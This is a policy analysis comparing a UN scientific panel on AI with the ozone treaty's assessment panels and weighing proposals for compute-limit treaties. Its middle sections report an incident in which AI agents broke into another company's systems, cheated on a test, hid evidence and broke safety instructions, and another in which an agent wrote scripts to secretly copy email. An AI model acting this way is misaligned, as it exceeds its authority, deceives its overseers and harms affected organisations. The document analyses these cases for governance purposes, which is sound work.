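The UN panel takes the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which it also cites on other points. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

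The report's breadth is a bigger weakness. It covers jobs, schools, minority languages, mental health, the environment and child safety, as the mandate requires. Many of these effects fall mostly within a single country. On Dimitrov's argument, better evidence about such effects gives governments little reason to make concessions to one another. The passages on cyberattacks and on controlling AI agents are most relevant to what states might agree, but they make up only a small part of the report.

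In a few places the panel also came close to prescribing. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, AI companies and scientists. The suggestion may be sensible, but because the UN created the panel, it gives governments that distrust the UN an easy reason to dismiss the rest.

At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, on 6 July, and lasted two days. Under its rules, the co-chairs produce a summary, and the Dialogue cannot adopt binding limits. Delegates had less than a week to read the report, whereas parties to the ozone treaty have about a year between a full assessment and the decisions based on it. The panel will have more time to prepare its full report, which is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent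 International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

The preliminary report supplies a way to estimate how quickly such reports age. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued,

growth in task length = 2^(months since the report ÷ months per doubling)

| Time elapsed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
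|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 months, from the panel's first report to its next | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 4 years, a full ozone assessment cycle | 116 times | 4,096 times |

The last row is a calculation, not a forecast, because nobody can safely extend such a trend for four years. A panel's conclusions also do not go out of date in proportion to task length. Even so, the ozone panels' schedule looks far too slow for AI. By the time the next report appears, even a yearly report could describe systems several times less capable than the ones governments are dealing with.

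### A brief ten weeks after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person directing the individual steps. The UN panel's first brief was about this breach, and it is the best evidence so far of how fast the panel can work. The table measures time from the end of the breach, using the date given in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

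| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach ended |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The breach ends | 0 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | 6 |
| 26 August | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes an independent investigation | 44 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief, and 22 countries adopt a declaration | 70 |
| 23 September | The UN Security Council meets on the risks of advanced AI | 72 |
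| 25 September | The White House announces a dialogue with China | 74 |

Seventy days is quick for a body of this kind. The ozone science panel took eleven months to answer the parties' 2023 question about HFC-23. The UN panel did not have to wait for a request, because its founding resolution lets it choose the subjects of its briefs. It also relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's report and earlier research rather than investigating for itself, so it published less than four weeks after METR did. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" on the eve of the General Assembly's annual debate, when heads of government were in New York.

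The main claim of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) is that three conditions for losing control of AI came together in an incident outside a laboratory: an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The paper offers two explanations. The first is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The second, which the panel considers graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel concluded that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents.

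Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes passages that give the reasoning behind the second explanation. An ordinary AI system makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and improving it usually reduces them. But if a system is pursuing the wrong goal, improving its ability to plan makes matters worse, because it pursues that goal more effectively. In the panel's view, the OpenAI agents were pursuing the wrong goal, since they consistently worked to cheat on a test and hide the evidence. If this is right, governments cannot count on better models to solve the problem.

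The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to predict severe loss of control or to estimate its probability or timing. It also wrote that its uncertainty was no evidence that AI will stay controllable. According to the panel's page *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations. The panel's position is honest, but governments still know only that a threshold may exist. They have no range for where it might lie, the kind of information that matters most in Barrett's model.

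It is also unclear whether the July incident was a loss of control. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The July incident does not meet that definition, because OpenAI regained control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, nevertheless called the incident a significant loss of control. Treaty negotiators who used the term would have to choose among these meanings, and their choice would determine whether the July incident counted.

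### Objections to the brief

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the panel had misread the incident. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because the company gave agents a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They want governments to hold the company liable instead of looking for a technical fix inside the model.

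They also objected to the panel's language. The brief warns that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also suggests that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that the text an agent produces shows what is plausible given its training and context, and is not a record of its motives.

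The objection about language is fair, because the panel could have described the same behaviour without attributing motives. The argument about causes is weaker, because the panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the default explanation, and a company can be careless while its training methods also produce agents that are hard to control. Liability deals mainly with carelessness. According to the passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, the brief did consider liability, and noted that courts would struggle to decide what caused a loss, what counted as reasonable care and how to cover losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues do not show that these difficulties are small.

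Litfin's account of knowledge brokers fits this dispute well. Nobody disagreed about what had happened in July, but the response depends on how governments interpret it. They will look at how companies train models if they blame a misaligned system, or at courts and insurers if they blame a careless company. The panel influenced which view governments took by choosing this incident for its first brief and putting "misalignment" in the title.

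### What governments did that week

On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". The declaration also pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed the brief and the declaration. He noted its call for governments to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

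Two days later France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, so AI incidents had begun to involve governments as well as companies.

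The United States did make an agreement about AI that week, with China and outside the UN. After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, named after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next meeting was to take place by November. In late September neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what it would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Without a shared definition of a serious incident, each government can decide that an incident at one of its own companies is too small to report.

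The dates suggest that the panel was not responsible for much of this, even though its brief came first or on the same day. Diplomats must have settled the wording of the 22-country declaration before the brief was public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the brief appeared. Governments had known about the breach since July, which gave them a reason to act that did not depend on the panel. The brief may have strengthened arguments that delegates were already making, but that effect is smaller and much harder to measure.

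### Measured against the five links

Both bodies have helped to raise the issue. The International AI Safety Report described the risk from agents before the July incident, and the UN brief presented that incident to the General Assembly with a scientific explanation. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 debate, compared with five in 2022. But the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2026 more than a billion people used conversational AI every week, so most delegations would have brought it up without any panel.

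Neither body has set a target for AI, whereas the ozone experts gave governments a chlorine level to aim for. The nearest equivalents are developers' own thresholds, but the UN panel found that these lack common tests and outside verification.

The two bodies have listed options for governments without establishing whether those options would work. The Safety Report's second update reviewed technical safeguards, and the UN brief described incident reporting and independent scrutiny in other industries. The ozone treaty's technology panel went much further in 1989, with the help of engineers whose companies faced binding limits. AI companies comment on the Safety Report's drafts, but no treaty deadline gives them a reason to share what their safeguards cost or how often those safeguards fail.

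There are no treaty limits yet to revise or to check for violations, but a panel could start by detecting incidents. The UN panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, but the panel has no monitoring of its own. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, some weeks earlier, one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Outsiders learned of this when the company chose to publish it, whereas the researchers who found the CFC-11 emissions did not need China's permission to sample the air.

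### What a three-year record can show

The record shows that a UN panel can start work over the objection of the leading AI power, publish within weeks when companies and independent investigators have already released the facts, and include far more experts from developing countries than the ozone science panel does. A panel could do well on all these points of process without changing what any government does.

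American policy is a first test of the panel's influence. In February the United States refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies, and in September, two days after the brief, it still warned against global governance. Its agreement with China was a real change, but the American government was already negotiating it and placed it outside the UN. The 22 countries in the declaration seem to have wanted human control of AI before the panel explained why that control might fail.

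The report due in May 2027 will allow a better test, because many governments have now stated their positions publicly and researchers can check whether they change. Researchers would also have to watch for new incidents, since another like July's could move governments more than any report and make the panel look influential.

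## Proposals for an AI panel tied to an agreement

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report inform governments that have no agreed limits to adjust in response. Most proposals for an AI panel leave the same gap, because they describe a body that reports but specify little about what governments must do next. Treaty drafts set limits, but few include an independent panel like those that serve the ozone treaty.

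### Panels without limits

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts from many countries would try to agree on the opportunities and dangers of the most advanced systems. It named the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, the IPCC and a similar panel on biodiversity as possible models. A separate organisation would set safety standards and perhaps check whether countries followed them. Bengio was one of the researchers, and several others worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

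Ho and colleagues doubted that the Commission would work well. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. The Commission might have to organise conferences and publish research agendas before it had enough research to review. If governments nominated the experts, political interests could also influence the findings, because AI lacks the established scientific discipline that helps climate scientists resist such pressure. They thought that smaller, less official panels might suit a fast-moving field better.

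Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an "IPCC for AI" in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) described a body that would report regularly on which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. The body would not do research or propose policies. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped companies would share information with it before any law required them to. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a summary of the plan, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

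Suleyman and Schmidt wanted scientists, not diplomats, to run their proposed AI panel. That makes it closer to the ozone panels than to the IPCC, whose summaries diplomats approve line by line. But their proposal did not include a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which requires governments to review their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals after each report.

Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, suggested dividing the work between two bodies. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the UN would build agreement among governments on broad policy questions, which could take time. Another organisation would use academic experts to report more often on extreme risks, and its findings would feed into the UN's work. The UN panel and the International AI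 Safety Report now divide the work in a similar way, but neither body's reports can change a limit.

### Treaties with limits

Developers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Systems trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable, and the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips that few companies make. Most treaty proposals therefore regulate systems above a certain number of FLOP. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25, a 10,000-fold difference. Under one proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Other researchers recommend revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

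Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty in which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above the threshold and could order those developers to pause. This would give each government its own experts, as in the Cold War cases where rivals accepted shared findings. But the paper's early 2025 list of existing institutes does not include a Chinese one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, has published a full draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some models available in 2025 had already exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Coalition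 Technical Body would monitor these runs, keep a list of permitted methods and propose changes to the limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The technical body's director could change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each of the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, would have a veto. This is much faster than an adjustment under the ozone treaty. However, the same body would both assess the danger and enforce the rules, while the ozone treaty separates these roles. A government might be less willing to accept the body's scientific findings if each new one could immediately stop its own companies' work.

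Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments would decide to relax such limits. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the ozone agreements, sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has served its purpose. Governments could let a council of experts decide, but he expects this to discourage some governments from joining, because they might be more or less cautious than the council or weigh unemployment differently against the danger of AI escaping human control.

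Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. He borrows this two-stage structure from the Vienna Convention, which set no limits of its own. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, he would set the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later.

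### How an ozone-style cycle would run

Governments would first have to agree on a limit that they could all measure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new system's abilities before training it, so they chose FLOP. A fixed number of FLOP becomes a weaker limit as training methods improve. The weights in the ozone treaty suggest a way to correct for this:

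counted computation = FLOP used × efficiency of the training method relative to a reference year

A developer whose methods were ten times as efficient as those of the reference year could then use only a tenth as many FLOP. A panel would estimate the efficiencies, as the ozone panels estimate ozone-depleting potentials. This would be harder for an AI panel, because chemists can study a gas in any well-equipped laboratory, whereas AI companies keep their best methods secret.

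Panels would then review the limit. One could assess whether systems trained just below it had become dangerous, and another whether safeguards worked and what they cost, much as the ozone treaty divides work between its science and technology panels. Tests of AI systems often give ambiguous evidence. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a system that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that can answer biology questions might still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

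The treaty would therefore have to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the panel had to show that systems were dangerous before governments lowered the limit, ambiguous results would leave the limit unchanged. If developers had to show that their systems were safe, as the treaty proponents Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want, the same results would block a system.

Governments would vote after the review. An adjustment to the ozone treaty binds even the countries that voted against it, but American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading AI systems, and a majority that outvoted either country could not count on its compliance. A possible compromise is the ozone treaty's original rule, which required the majority to account for at least half of total consumption. If an AI treaty applied this rule to computing power, a country with more than half of the total could block any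 change alone, while one with a third would need allies to do so.

The treaty would also need a rule for when governments cannot agree. Under the ozone treaty, the old limit stays in force. In Finke's proposal, the whole agreement can expire, so a government that dislikes the limits could end them by refusing to compromise.

Finally, somebody would have to check compliance. Scher and colleagues would require countries to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, so the largest undeclared cluster would need

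time to reach 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12) = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 100 times as long, or two years without interruption. Developers could try to spread a run across many small clusters, so the draft also calls for governments to monitor chip sales. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse AI products from states that had not passed a check, much as they bar flights from countries without international certification. This would resemble the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members.

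Parts of each step already exist, but nothing connects them.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed threshold | EU law treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk; companies set their own capability thresholds | A limit accepted by the United States and China |
| Panel review | The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report | A threshold to review and a date by which governments must respond |
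| Vote to change the limit | EU officials can revise the EU's own figure | An international body that can change a limit |
| Check on compliance | Safety institutes test some models; companies and outside investigators publish accounts of incidents | A register of chips and a right to inspect |

### How often governments would need to review the limits

A four-year cycle would be much too slow. If the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute also estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it could grow about 4,000-fold between reviews. With yearly reviews, it would grow about 8-fold between them.

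These figures understate the problem, because governments need time to agree on a new limit and bring it into force. On the ozone treaty's current timetable, a limit based on the science report due at the end of 2026 could take effect around the middle of 2028. Just before governments replace a limit, the report behind it is as old as

age of the report = time between reviews + time from report to binding limit

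The table shows how much the length of tasks would grow over that time. The last column uses the slower seven-month doubling time that the UN panel cited.

| Schedule | Age of the report | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 4 years, 18 months to take effect | 66 months | 93,000 times | 690 times |
| Yearly review, 6 months to take effect | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
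| Yearly review, 2 months to take effect | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |
| Review every 2 months, 1 month to take effect | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |

The first row shows that an ozone schedule would not work, though it is not a forecast. Shortening the delay after a yearly review from six months to two would halve the growth at the faster rate. Only a review every couple of months would come close to keeping up, and governments rarely agree on anything that quickly. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the arduous negotiations, led by Costa Rica and Spain, needed just to create the UN panel. Governments could instead meet once a year and let a technical body tighten the limit between meetings, within a range they had set in advance.

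Limits on computation also weaken as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better methods account for all of that drop, a system that needed 10^24 FLOP when a treaty began would need 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after four. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run of 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and 16 chips could finish it in about a week. The estimates may also include cheaper chips, in which case the limit would weaken more slowly. Because better methods weaken the limit, the draft also restricts research into them.

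The timing calculation depends on a measure developed by METR, which warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure systems that complete work taking a skilled person more than 16 hours. If the length of work that systems can complete doubles every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a full working month, about 167 hours, in 14 months. Evaluators would then need month-long tasks and reliable estimates of how long people take to do them. A treaty that relied on this measure might be unable to use it when systems were most capable.

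### How far AI resembles the ozone problem

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, available alternatives and financial arrangements that made the treaty attractive to developing countries. It adds that AI moves faster than environmental problems, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

AI most resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers, since only a handful of companies train the leading systems. That number could grow if training costs keep falling. A tenfold drop every two years would cut the cost of a $100 million system to $1 million in four years. Released systems are also hard to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released. CFCs kept leaking from old refrigerators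 after production ended, but each refrigerator held a fixed amount, whereas anyone can copy a released model.

Governments can count FLOP, as they can count tonnes of CFCs, but nobody knows how much harm a given amount of FLOP would cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to model the risks of AI. The methods used in nuclear power and aerospace require engineers to specify in advance how a machine can fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose system. Rules in the European Union and California call for developers to assess large-scale risks but mostly leave the methods undefined. Delegates in Copenhagen had a table showing how many years sooner chlorine levels would fall if they ended CFC production early, but an AI panel could not yet produce a comparable table for a lower FLOP limit.

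Outsiders detected CFC-11 by sampling the air, but they cannot detect a dangerous AI system that way. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can tell that a company may be training a system, but not what the system can do. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from aviation and shipping, where international bodies set technical standards and authorities investigate accidents. An AI panel with similar powers to investigate incidents would not have to rely on what companies chose to publish.

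Experts are divided about AI, but they were also divided about ozone when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Disagreement about AI may last much longer, however. Scientists could fly aircraft into the ozone hole to measure what was destroying the ozone, but nobody can run an equivalent test on AI systems that do not exist yet.

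The comparison with ozone is weaker on substitutes. Refrigerator makers needed a gas that carried heat, and ozone damage was a side effect, so chemists could look for a gas that didn't cause it. Advanced AI is both valuable and dangerous because it can carry out difficult tasks on its own. Narrower systems could replace it for some purposes, and Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. Better safeguards would be another substitute, but safeguards are not yet reliable. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

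AI differs from CFCs most in its military value, so many researchers compare it with nuclear weapons instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies and is hard to detect.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can still show which approaches would fail. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might object in the same way to an AI limit that let American companies keep more powerful systems than China was allowed to build.

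### Objections to an AI panel

An AI panel might serve the interests of companies or governments instead of informing them. AI company executives were among the first to propose one, and a limit that kept out new competitors could benefit the largest developers. Finke warns that companies would work to satisfy any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not their systems had become safer, while others might try to keep the limit after it had stopped being useful.

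The ozone technology panel uses company engineers. An AI treaty could do the same to assess safeguards, but exclude developers' employees from the panel that reviews the threshold. Limiting government influence would be harder, because a government has less reason to trust experts it did not choose.

A panel could also make experts seem to agree more than they do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposed the plan for an AI panel that followed the Bletchley summit. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* calls the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative". Bommasani supports building consensus on AI policy but argues that no established process for it exists. He recommends the IPCC's practice of reporting uncertainty and competing interpretations instead of forcing agreement. A panel that reviewed a FLOP limit could go further and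 publish each member's estimate. Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks the survey could reveal unexpected agreement across borders.

Governments might use a panel as an excuse to wait. This is a serious objection to a panel without a treaty, because governments could keep asking for more evidence while developers faced no limits. The objection is weaker if limits are already in force, as under the ozone treaty or in Finke's proposal, because waiting then leaves them in place. The treaty should also set the dates of the panel's reports, or governments could argue about the schedule for years, as they have in the IPCC.

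Another panel could duplicate the work of the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and the national safety institutes. Bommasani warns that parallel attempts to reach consensus can divide experts. Early ozone reviews support this warning, since national assessments that contradicted one another had little effect. But duplication can help check data, as it did when scientists in Moscow and Washington processed the same earthquake records. An AI treaty could therefore have several institutes test the same systems and one panel interpret the results.

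The United States may not accept any panel created by the UN. In 2025, Bommasani thought President Trump's September remarks to the UN might jeopardize its AI panel. The panel has survived without American support, but the US government prefers to deal with China directly. The two governments could appoint a joint technical group outside the UN to support their new AI dialogue. Each could send experts it trusted, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988.

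A joint group would have drawbacks too. Ho and colleagues note that small groups of countries can decide more easily but may struggle to persuade others to join later. Other governments would have no part in producing the evidence and little reason to trust it. Some could quickly become competitors if they acquired enough chips, since developers have built a data centre for training leading AI systems in as little as four months, according to estimates Finke uses.
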